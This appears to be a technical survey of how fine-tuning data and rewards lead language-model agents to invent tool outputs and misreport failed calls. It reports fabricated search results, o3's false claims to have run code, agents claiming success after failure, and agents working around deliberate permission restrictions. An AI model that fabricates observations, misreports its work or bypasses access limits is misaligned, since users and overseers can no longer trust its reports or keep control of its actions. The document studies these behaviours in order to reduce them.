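ActObs and ECHO train models on text that a terminal returned, but training data can also contain results that a model made up. If such a result is inside the model's own turn, the usual mask gives it the same weight as the rest of the turn, which directly trains the model to fabricate tool outputs.

The usual mask goes by role, meaning whose turn a token is in. A mask can also go by producer, meaning who generated the token. The two treat a share price after a tool call differently:

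| Who wrote the price | Where it is | Weight by role | Weight by producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Tool's turn | 0 | 0 |
| The tool | Model's turn | 1 | 0 |
| The model | Model's turn | 1 | 1 |

The case in the middle row occurs in systems such as *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), which runs the model's code and appends the real output to the text the model is still writing. A mask based on who produced the text excludes that output from the loss, but neither mask excludes a price the model invented.

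### Transcripts with invented or missing sources

A developer can have one model write an entire training conversation, including the tool's replies. If the developer saves those replies as separate tool turns, the role mask excludes them from the loss, and the student model learns only to read them. But the generating model may write the tool call, the result (`{"price": 148.20}`) and the answer as one block. If that block is saved as a single assistant turn, the student learns to write the result itself instead of ending its turn after the call.

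Even if only 5 percent of the tool calls in the training data continue straight into an invented result, a student model that matches this rate has a 64 percent chance of inventing at least one result in 20 calls.

Editing a transcript can also remove the source of an answer. Suppose a teacher model looks up Apple's share price, and the training program later deletes the tool's reply to shorten the transcript. The answer still contains the price, $150.75, so a student model trained on the transcript learns to state a price that nothing in its context supports.

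*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with deleted instructions instead of deleted tool results. A skill is a package of instructions that a harness loads into an agent's context. To teach a model to work without the skill, developers let it solve tasks with the skill loaded, delete the skill from the successful transcripts and fine-tune the same model on them. In one transcript, the agent noted that a file was missing and continued, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." Once the guidance is deleted, training on this sentence teaches the model to cite text it cannot see.

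Liu and colleagues call this context misalignment. A sentence counts only if it explicitly refers to a source that is absent from the context. "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" counts if there is no guide, but "I should open the container" doesn't, because it is just a plan. A wrong action doesn't count either. To label the training transcripts, another model judges each sentence with and without the skill in context, and marks those whose reference is supported only when the skill is present. A trained model's error rate is the share of test transcripts with at least one unsupported reference. Human reviewers agreed with 255 of the 260 positive judgements they checked.

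Between 18 and 75 percent of the successful training transcripts contained such a reference, depending on the model and the tasks. Telling the teacher not to mention the skill raised the share from 38.9 to 51.9 percent on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, and some transcripts cited the instruction not to mention it.

The researchers therefore trained a detector to find the sentences. It compares the probability the model assigns to each sentence with and without the skill. A skill makes good plans more probable too, so the detector also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence. The researchers then either masked the selected sentences or had another model rewrite them so that they no longer needed the skill.

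The table shows the share of test transcripts with an unsupported reference. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual grid puzzles.

| Model and tasks | No correction | Masking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WebShop | 46.0% | 3.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ARC-AGI-1 | 15.75% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 33.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | 12.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
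| Qwen3.5-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 37.25% | 10.25% | 6.0% |

Masking did not measurably reduce task success in any of the six settings. For the 4B model, it excluded at most 1.21 percent of the tokens from the loss. Masking a similar number of randomly chosen sentences left the WebShop rate at 49.4 percent, so the effect depended on which sentences were masked. Reducing the weight of the selected sentences, rather than masking them fully, left more unsupported references.

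After 60 updates of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the uncorrected models solved more tasks, but they still made unsupported references at 69 to 86 percent of their earlier rate. The reward depended on whether the agent completed the task, which it can do while citing a guide that doesn't exist.

These experiments don't involve invented tool results, but the same mechanism should apply to them. If anything, a missing tool result is harder to correct. The plan is still worth learning once the reference to the skill is removed, because instructions can become part of a model's general behaviour. But if the tool's reply is missing, the student shouldn't learn to state today's share price, so the developer has to restore the reply or drop the answer.

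### Code that nobody ran

A model solving a maths problem might write a short Python program that adds up the primes below 20, then a line labelled "Output" with the number 77. The sum is correct, and the model may well have worked it out, but the output is still a fabricated observation if no interpreter ran the program.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasons in code it cannot run. About 65 percent of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, contained such code. Of those answers, 60.9 percent were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. The 65 percent figure includes all answers with code, so the share that also present a guessed result as program output may be lower.

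Rewarding correct answers should make unexecuted code more common, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer contains code. The two accuracy figures imply an overall accuracy of 49.4 percent. If all the answers formed a single GRPO group, those with code would have an average advantage of +0.23 and those without it −0.43, so training would favour answers with code.

The habit also grew when the reward carried no information. In one experiment, each answer had a 50 percent chance of scoring 1, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the researchers rewarded correct answers. With rewards like this, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90 percent or more. More frequent code can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy would rise by only 11.5 points even if every answer contained code and 60.9 percent of them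 were right.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the clipping in GRPO. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, if a token starts at 90 percent probability, clipping stops downward pushes once it falls to 72 percent, but never stops upward pushes, because the upper limit would be 108 percent. Random pushes in both directions can therefore make common behaviour more common.

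Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists two alternatives. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 percent. The other is that the model was already strong at maths and the clipping effect is too small to matter. The review leaves the question open. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

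The dispute is mainly about accuracy. Whatever its cause, the increase in unexecuted code shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit from earlier training even when no reward targets it. Shao and colleagues trace the habit to pretraining. Qwen's training data may have included solutions in which a real interpreter's output followed the code, and a model trained on that text without masking the output would learn to write both. Their results don't establish this conjecture.

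Some developers train this kind of prediction openly. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model to predict what a program will output for a given input, so that it can check its own solutions by simulating them. The reward is +1 if the prediction matches the real output and −1 if it doesn't. It therefore depends on what the program really returns, whereas a reward for solving a maths problem doesn't check any output the model claims to have seen along the way.

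*ExecVerify* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict inputs and outputs often misread conditions in the code and describe loop iterations that never happen. A user could therefore get the right output from such a model with a false explanation of how the code produced it. The paper's own training method also rewards correct answers about the intermediate steps.

### Search results from the model's memory

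*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to act as their own search engine. The prompt tells the model that it can call a search engine, but also that "you should return the top searched results" between a pair of tags. The model writes the query, the results and the answer in one go. A correct answer in the required format scores 1, a correct answer in the wrong format 0.9, and a wrong answer in the right format 0.1. The required format consists of reasoning, searches and results, so the reward directly encourages the model to write results itself.

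With Llama-3.2-3B, the trained model answered 35.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over six question sets, compared with 20.7 percent for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. Versions of the same instruction-tuned model trained with the Search-R1 and ZeroSearch methods reached 28.2 and 28.5 percent, although they could use Google during the test. With Qwen2.5-7B, the self-searching model scored lower than both, at 30.2 percent compared with 35.9 percent for Search-R1 and 37.5 percent for ZeroSearch.

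The invented results can look convincing. When asked who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*, the trained Llama model wrote several search results that began "According to Wikipedia" or "According to IMDb" and named Barbara Windsor. The reference answer was also Barbara Windsor, so a reward for the answer would have reinforced the invented citations too. In another example, the Qwen model wrote a result stating that the Philadelphia Eagles had not won a Super Bowl since 1980 and, in the same sentence, that they last won in 2017. Its final answer, 2017, was again correct.

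A model's memory is unreliable for less familiar facts. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the Llama-3.2-3B model was right 4.5 percent of the time when it wrote the search results itself and 45.5 percent when it received real ones. A user who saw only the transcripts would see neatly formatted search results in both cases.

Fan and colleagues also tested masking the self-written results, and two Llama models trained with GRPO did better with the mask. The usual argument for a mask in reinforcement learning doesn't apply here, because the model sampled this text itself. The researchers suggest that the mask keeps the model from simply copying its results and makes it reason more.

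The outcome was different with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on the test questions themselves and treats the model's most common answer as correct. Three of the four models did better without the mask:

| Model | Accuracy with mask | Accuracy without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.3% | 48.4% |

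Neither comparison shows that masking makes a model invent fewer results. In the GRPO runs, Llama-3.1-8B searched more often with the mask than without it. The model writes a result after each query, so it probably invented more results too. The mask covers the text between the result tags, but attempts that contain such text still tend to earn more reward. If the opening tag is not masked, training also makes the model more likely to begin a result.

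A model trained this way can still use a real search engine if the harness replaces its invented results with real ones. With up to three Google searches per question, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 30.2 to 47.9 percent and Llama-3.2-3B's from 35.2 to 41.9 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 43.1 to 35.5 percent. Fan and colleagues suspect that the real results differed too much from those Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write.

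The models use the same format as Search-R1, so a checker that reads only the finished text can't distinguish an invented result from a real one. The checker can enforce a search agent's format rule against invented results only if it also knows which tokens the model sampled. It can then reject any attempt in which the model itself wrote the tag that opens a result.

### Proposed causes of o3's false claims

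In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have used tools it didn't have. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. Transluce found similar behaviour in o1 and o3-mini.

SegmentFault, a site for software developers, summarises several possible causes that the report offers. Some could apply to any language model. Pretraining teaches models to continue with plausible text, whether or not it is true. Training on human approval can make a model agree with a user who assumes that it ran the code. If a grader can't check whether a tool ran, the model may also learn that saying it ran gets a better score. A model trained with a code tool may act as if it still has the tool when a tester takes it away.

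The other two hypotheses concern reasoning models such as o3. One is that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward the model for admitting that it can't solve a problem. The other is that the system removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context between turns, so the model may invent a method when a user asks how it found a number.

These are hypotheses, and outsiders can't retrain o3 to test them, but experiments on smaller models make two of them more plausible. Shao and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can make unexecuted code more common, and Liu and colleagues showed that models learn to cite sources hidden from them during training. To test the lost-reasoning hypothesis directly, researchers could ask an open model how it reached its answer, with and without its earlier reasoning in the context, and count the false claims.

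Halstead and Westover propose another cause for similar behaviour in o3-mini. They gave the model a program, told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and asked for the result. In their view, the model's reasoning shows that it sometimes knows it hasn't done the work when it claims it has. They hypothesise that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, and suggest experiments that could distinguish this explanation from the alternatives.

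### Keeping invented results out of training

Before fine-tuning, a program can check every result and every claim of having run something against the harness's log of real calls. It should check the final version of each transcript, after any shortening, because the student trains on that version. Searching for suspicious words is a poor substitute. On WebShop, Liu and colleagues' detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86 to 89 percent, while word matching scored less than 6 percent. The program also should not flag legitimate calculations, such as a percentage change the model worked out from two real prices.

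When the program finds an invented result after a valid call, the simplest correction is to cut the transcript right after the call and add a turn-end token with a loss weight of 1. The student then learns to make the call and wait. Masking only the invented result would not teach the student what to do after the call.

If the harness records during the run which text came from the model and which came from a tool, developers can use those labels to exclude real tool outputs from the training loss, even when they appear inside the model's turn. They still need the filter for invented outputs, because the model wrote those and the mask leaves them in.

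In reinforcement learning, the harness can prevent many invented results by stopping generation when the model makes a tool call. R1-Code-Interpreter stops generation when it detects a finished code block, then inserts the real output under a separate heading. As with Search-R1, the model could still write a result without making a call, so the scoring has to cover this case.

When the model writes the tool result itself, it helps to leave the invented text in the loss and give the whole attempt a low score, because training then makes that text less probable. The score may have to be below zero. Suppose only one of four attempts gives the correct answer, and it does so with an invented search result. If the checker lowers that attempt's score from 1 to 0, all four scores are equal and the group gives GRPO no training signal. If the score is −1 instead, the attempt gets an advantage of −1.73,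 and training makes the whole attempt less probable, including the invented result.

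## Training on failed calls followed by honest reports

Whether a model invents a share price after a failed call depends on which answers follow failed calls in the training data, or which of those answers earn a reward. Masking tool outputs can't prevent the invention, because the invented price is in the answer, and every scheme that trains an agent to answer applies loss to the answer.

### One failed call, two answers

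In this version of the Apple example, the tool runs but returns no price. A training transcript ends with either answer A or answer B.

| Part | Content | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A question about Apple's current share price | 0 |
| Tool call | `get_stock_price`, with the symbol `AAPL` | 1 |
| Observation | `{"status": "ok", "data": null}` | 0 |
| Answer A | Apple's share price is $148.20. | 1 |
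| Answer B | The price service returned no data, so I can't give you the current price. | 1 |

Answer A trains the model to state a price after an empty result. Because 148.20 doesn't appear earlier in the transcript, the model can reduce the loss on those digits only by learning which prices are plausible for Apple. Training on many such examples makes it better at guessing prices.

Answer B has the opposite effect. The model can predict the words "returned no data" from the `null` in the tool's reply, so training on this answer teaches it to look for signs of failure in what it reads.

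The first few words largely decide the outcome. Once the model has written "Apple's share price is $", a number is almost certain to follow. If it still gives that opening a 10 percent probability after an empty result, it will invent a price about 10 percent of the time, however well it has learned the rest of answer B. (The two answers could also form a preference pair, which would train on the contrast directly.)

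### What a success filter removes

Developers often build fine-tuning data by letting a strong model attempt many tasks and keeping only the runs whose final answer matches a reference. Wang, Li and colleagues note in *Learning From Failure* (2024) that this filtering can discard more than 60 percent of the runs on difficult tasks.

The filter treats an honest failure report like any other wrong answer. In 1,000 hypothetical runs where a tool is permanently down, the agent might report the failure in 850 and invent a value in 150, with 15 of the invented values happening to match the reference. The filter drops all 850 reports and keeps the 15 lucky guesses, which become the only training examples of what to do when a tool stays down. Lucky guesses are rare for share prices but more common for questions with few possible answers, such as whether an order has shipped.

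If no guess matches, the student model's training data contains no examples of dead tools, and nearly every tool reply in it leads to an answer that contains the requested value. Any other response to a failed call has to come from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

Wang, Li and colleagues kept the failed runs and labelled them by adding an instruction to each task. The instruction was to solve the task correctly if the run had succeeded and incorrectly if it had failed. At test time they used only the "correctly" version. Trained on 2,000 successful maths runs, LLaMA-2-7B reached an average accuracy of 55.9 percent. Adding 10,000 failed runs raised this to 63.4 percent without labels and 64.6 percent with them. Adding 10,000 labelled failures from a weaker model instead lowered accuracy from 55.9 to 52.7 percent.

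These accuracy gains show that failed runs contain useful steps, but the labels don't separate honest reports from made-up answers. A run counts as "failed" if its final answer is wrong, whether or not any tool call failed. An agent that wrote "the search returned nothing" would get the same label as one that made up an answer, so the student would learn to avoid both when asked for a correct solution. Methods such as ECHO also use failed runs, but to teach the model to predict tool outputs, which doesn't directly teach it how to report a failure.

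### How often agents misreport a failure

Sethi and colleagues tested gemini-2.5-flash on 16 kinds of fictional company systems, in which retrying never helped. The share of fabrications and unfaithful refusals was 14.1 percent under their deployment-style prompt, which included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. The share was 10.2 percent under a neutral prompt and 24.7 percent under the prompt that comes with CrewAI, an agent framework. They also checked the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

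The type of failure made a much larger difference. These are the rates under the deployment-style prompt, with 86 items for each type:

| What the tool returned | Status it declared | Fabrications and unfaithful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder for a redacted value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| A reply without the requested field | OK | 14.0% |
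| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A time-out | Error | 0.0% |

The model reported failures accurately when they were explicit in the tool's reply. It made mistakes when it had to infer that the reply was useless, especially if the reply contained something else where the value should have been. It also hardly ever warned the user, and only one of 5,111 answers across the study gave a value with a caveat.

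Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They injected faults into 30 tasks and ran four agents a total of 2,100 times. The agents answered correctly in 45.6 percent of the runs, reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 17.3 percent. This last rate varied widely by agent, from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

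Incomplete results had the highest fabrication rate, at 38.3 percent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true figure was $48,750. In Sethi and colleagues' test, cut-off replies rarely led to fabrication because the cut removed the value the user had asked for. In the revenue example, the remaining rows were enough to compute a believable total.

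The agent in the revenue example added real rows correctly but wrongly claimed that they were all the rows. It did not make up a tool result. Kaynar and colleagues count every wrong answer stated as fact as a fabrication, so their rates include cases like this and ordinary mistakes. This may be one reason they find rates of 13 to 15 percent even after declared errors such as time-outs, where Sethi and colleagues find almost no fabrication. The tasks Kaynar and colleagues use also have several steps, so an agent that fails at one step still has other material it can use to build a wrong answer.

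A short instruction already prevents many of these errors. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a line before its answer that gave the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. This reduced the rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent, or 6 answers out of 688. It helped less when they added it to the longer prompts of three frameworks:

| Prompt | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
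| Deployment-style | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| CrewAI (half of the domains) | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

The instruction names most of the failure types in the test, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, so it may work less well on failures it doesn't mention. Kaynar and colleagues tried a more general instruction to report unavailable data and never make up values. It lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, and the rate after denied permissions from 15 to 6 percent. When results were incomplete, the rate was 38 percent without the instruction and 40 percent with it, because an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed.

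Training that only matches the results of these instructions is hard to justify, because the instructions take almost no effort to add. Training can help most when data is incomplete or when a long system prompt weakens the effect of an added instruction.

### Training agents to recover from errors

An agent can recover from a failed call by retrying, correcting its arguments or switching to another tool, and then answer with a real value. Training on transcripts of such recoveries reduces the number of situations in which an agent might invent a value, but these transcripts never show an error that the agent can't get past. To teach reporting, a developer needs transcripts in which the failure persists and the agent tells the user.

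In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach an agent to recover from faulty tool calls. They start with ordinary GRPO, in which the agent makes eight attempts at each request. When an attempt contains a faulty call, a second model writes an error message for it. The program adds the call and the message to the context, and the agent makes a new group of attempts from that point. The agent therefore practises on the errors it currently makes, whereas a fixed set of examples becomes outdated as the agent improves.

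A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B writes the messages. It is given the correct call and has to provide a useful hint without revealing that call. Human reviewers found no leak in 96 of 100 sampled messages.

On BFCL v4, a benchmark for tool use over several turns, Qwen3-8B solved 46.75 percent of the tasks after this training, compared with 42.75 percent after GRPO alone. Its success rate in runs with at least one error rose by 5.7 points on average. When every fault produced the same generic error message, the model solved 44.0 percent of the tasks, so most of the gain depended on specific messages. In a file-management task, the model trained with GRPO alone responded to an invalid path by inventing a parameter for the command that lists files, while the recovery-trained model searched for the file with `find`.

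That example suggests that recovery training can reduce tool-call hallucination. But the benchmark scores don't measure what the agent tells the user when it fails to recover, and the reward gives it no reason to report the failure honestly. The reward covers format, length and correctness. Half of the correctness score depends on whether the agent chose the correct tool, and half on how closely its arguments match those of the correct call. A failure report contains no call, so it earns nothing for correctness.

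Four attempts after an error might score as follows on this part of the reward:

| Attempt | Correctness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | +1.00 |
| Right tool, arguments half right | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Right tool, arguments half right | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Honest failure report | 0 | −1.67 |

The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375. Training would make the half-right calls more probable and the report much less probable. This makes sense within the method, because the agent caused the errors and a correct call always exists. But the agent gets a lot of practice at calling again after an error and none at recognising that no call will work.

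### Mixing recoveries and reports

For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected failures into tasks from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use transcripts, and had GPT-5 write how the agent should continue. About 80 percent of their 50,000 training transcripts contain a failure, and the rest have none. They also added a loss term that gives extra weight to the text after a "Recovery:" tag.

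How a transcript should end depends on the error. After a server error, the guideline is to retry with increasing pauses and report the failure if three or four attempts fail. After a 403 error, the agent should stop immediately and report that the user lacks permission.

The printed source material doesn't always follow these guidelines. The researchers built example transcripts from a dictionary of failures and responses. In the entry for authentication and permission errors, including 403, the agent refreshes its tokens, regenerates credentials and changes the proxy settings. The scripted tool reply at the end reads "Proxy credentials updated; connection succeeded." A student that learned from this entry would keep trying when the guideline is to stop. It would also learn to expect successful replies to actions that its tools may not be able to perform.

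One of PALADIN's measures counts how often an agent falsely claims success after a failure. The table shows these false claims as a percentage of all failures. The success-only models learned from successful ToolBench transcripts. The full PALADIN system also compares each error at run time with more than 55 stored examples and applies the recovery action from the closest one.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Success-only | PALADIN without stored examples | Full PALADIN |
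|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 71% | 32% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43% | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 40% | 19% | 27% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 35% | 43% | 19% |

The full PALADIN system made the fewest false claims. But without the stored examples, three of the four models trained on failures did worse than their success-only counterparts. PALADIN's advantage over success-only training may therefore come mostly from the guidance these examples provide at run time, which works more like an added instruction than like training. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports many of the same figures for its main test and its test with unfamiliar errors, so the results without stored examples may come from a different set of tasks.

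Success-only training also reduced false claims by 11 to 48 points compared with no fine-tuning. This appears to conflict with the argument that training only on successes teaches models to invent results. The filter removes good examples of how to handle failure, but fine-tuning on the remaining data may still make a model more careful with tools in general. The test can't establish whether this explains the result, partly because GPT-5 wrote the training continuations, simulated the tools and graded the results. A model that had learned to handle failures as GPT-5 does would have had an advantage in the grading.

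Vuddanti and colleagues also describe a version trained on the injected failures without GPT-5's continuations. They say it tended to retry once, and that it made more false claims because the data lacked proper endings. This is the closest they come to testing what the endings contribute, but they give no figures for it.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool such as the web browser or made it return error codes. Other tasks lacked an image that the user asked about, or required network access or hardware that the model didn't have.

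Rewarding a model for admitting failure gives an honest report a higher score than a wrong guess, which rewarding only correct answers doesn't do. The model can then learn honest reporting from impossible tasks that would otherwise teach it nothing or teach it to guess.

OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3. For AbstentionBench, a set of questions that often have no valid answer, the table shows how often a model failed to decline when it should have. The other rows show the share of deceptive responses.

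| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The reductions on broken tools and missing images are large, and they concern the same behaviour that Transluce reported in o3. But the two models differ in much more than this training, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without it. The improvement is also largest on tests that closely resemble the training tasks, and small on AbstentionBench, which other researchers built. The model may have mainly learned to recognise the situations it was trained on, although AbstentionBench may also be harder.

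OpenAI has continued to test for these behaviours, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking it added two that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" and "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A checker that only confirms that a tool ran would miss the second, because a model can call a tool without needing its result.

A reward for honesty also needs a grader that can recognise an invented answer. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's final answer and can send it back for revision. An early version used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones, so a reward based on it would have penalised correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

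The later version uses code to check whether the values in the answer appear in a tool's output or follow from the rows the agent retrieved. This check, together with warnings during the run, reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. When results were incomplete, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half the rows still follows from the rows the agent received. A training reward based on the same check would also miss these incorrect totals.

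### Giving up too early

An agent that reports failure at the first error never invents a value, but it leaves solvable tasks unsolved. Kaynar and colleagues' agents often stopped early without any special training. After a time-out, a network error or a locked database, each retry had a 50 percent chance of working, so four retries would have given a 94 percent chance of success. But 25 to 39 percent of runs with these errors ended without a result. Most of these runs probably ended in an honest report of failure, although the figure includes some that gave no answer at all.

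The size of the reward for a report determines whether training makes this worse. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer 0 and an honest report r. If a retry works with probability s, the two strategies earn on average:

report immediately: r

retry once, then report if it fails: s + (1 − s) × r

If a correct answer earns 1, an honest report earns r, and a retry succeeds with probability s, then retrying before reporting earns s × (1 − r) more on average than reporting at once. With s = 0.5 and r = 0.5, it earns 0.75 instead of 0.5. If a report earns as much as a correct answer, the advantage disappears, and even a small penalty for extra steps would teach the agent to give up at once. The reward for a report also has to be higher than g, the probability that an invented answer matches the reference, because inventing earns g on average. For a question with four equally likely answers,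 r should lie between 0.25 and 1.

A developer can give full credit for honest failure reports on tasks known to be impossible, as long as other tasks teach the agent to keep trying. The same error message has to occur in both kinds of task. If every time-out in training comes from a dead tool, the agent loses no reward by stopping at the first one. Some time-outs therefore need to clear after a retry, so that the agent has to try again to distinguish a temporary failure from a permanent one. The same mix works for supervised fine-tuning, with some transcripts in which a retry succeeds and others in which several retries fail and the agent reports the failure.

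For some errors, stopping is the better response even when a workaround exists. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions in one experiment, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on tasks with a file it wasn't permitted to read rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. These count as recoveries, but on a company's system the restriction may be deliberate. Training data that rewards every successful workaround would teach an agent to override deliberate restrictions too.

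Training on failure reports could also lead a model to report a failure when the tool worked. Sethi and colleagues' test can't detect this, because none of its tool replies is usable. A model that wrote FAILED every time and gave the tool's reply as the reason would get a perfect score. To guard against this, a developer can pair each failure with a success. In the Apple example, a second transcript would have the same request and call, but the tool would return 150.75 and the answer would state that price. Before the answer, the two transcripts differ only in the tool's reply, so the model has to use the reply to predict the answer.

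### Failures that look like data

Error codes are the easiest tool failures to build into training, but gemini-2.5-flash already reported declared errors correctly in almost every case, so training it on server errors and time-outs would teach it little. It failed on redacted, corrupted and outdated replies, so those are the ones worth collecting. PALADIN's catalogue includes some of these, such as malformed JSON and fields of the wrong type. OpenAI's missing images are similar because the model isn't told that the image is absent.

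A model can only learn to report problems it can detect. If a tool returns 50 of 100 rows and the reply looks like a complete one, nothing in the transcript indicates that rows are missing. Training the model to say "the data is incomplete" in this case would teach it to doubt complete results at random, for the same reason that training on an invented price teaches it to guess. The transcript needs a step that reveals the problem. For example, the agent might first query the table's row count, get 100, and then notice that it received only 50 rows. The model can then learn to make this check.

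Agents seldom check tool results on their own. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, when tools returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once in 91 percent of runs. Written reasoning seems to reduce fabrication. When agents acted without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent on incomplete results. Honest training examples should therefore include the reasoning that leads from the tool's reply to the report, and the training loss should include that reasoning.

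Some failures can be handled without training. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into declared errors before they reach the model. A harness can do this for null values and known placeholders, but it can't detect missing rows unless it has the expected row count.

They also propose using the status line as a training target. A developer could run a model with their instruction on a mix of working and broken tools, keep the transcripts with a correct status and an honest answer, delete the instruction, and fine-tune the model on the result. In their tests, well over 99 percent of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports, so the transcripts should be good training data. The developer would still have to remove sentences that refer to the deleted instruction, and read the answers as well as the status lines, because a few responses combined a correct FAILED with a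 false explanation.

### Isolating the effect of honest reports

None of these works compares two fine-tuning sets that differ only in whether lasting failures end in an honest report. An experiment could train three copies of a model, each on the same number of tokens: one on successes, one on successes and recoveries, and one on successes, recoveries and honest reports of failure. Comparing them with a fourth copy that gets the status instruction but none of this training would show whether the training is worth the effort.

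The test should mix broken, temporarily failing and working tools so that invented values, premature reports and false alarms can be counted separately. A model can improve on the first while getting worse on the others. Some types of failure should appear only in the test. For instance, a model trained on null values and error codes could be tested on outdated replies and missing rows.

The test also has to be large, because gemini-2.5-flash misreported only 6 of 688 failures when given the status instruction. A trained model that misreported 3 would be hard to distinguish from it.

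## Preference training against tool hallucination

Preference training can directly penalize an invented tool result, because each example includes a response to avoid as well as one to prefer. Fine-tuning on good transcripts makes invented results less likely only by making other text more likely, and a loss mask leaves them untrained. Researchers have mostly used preference training to reduce faulty tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist. Its effect on invented results is much less certain.

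### One pair under DPO

DPO computes this loss for each pair of responses:

loss = −log σ(β × (change in preferred − change in rejected))

Each change is a response's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and β determines how quickly the loss falls as the gap between the two changes grows.

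At the start of training, neither log-probability has changed, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The preferred response is now 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5), or 0.474. The gradient on each response is proportional to 1 − σ, so it has shrunk by about a quarter. With β = 0.5, the same changes would shrink it by 85 percent, so a larger β makes the gradient fall off sooner.

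A preference pair aimed at fabricated observations could use the Apple example. Both responses begin with the same call to `get_stock_price`. The preferred response then ends the turn, while the rejected one continues with a made-up result, `{"price": 148.20}`. Because the call appears in both, its tokens cancel out of the loss, and training acts only on what follows.

However, the loss depends only on the gap. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, the loss is also 0.474, even though both responses have become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) finds that rejected responses dominate the loss, so DPO often fails to make preferred responses more likely. The paper proposes a version that limits the rejected response's influence.

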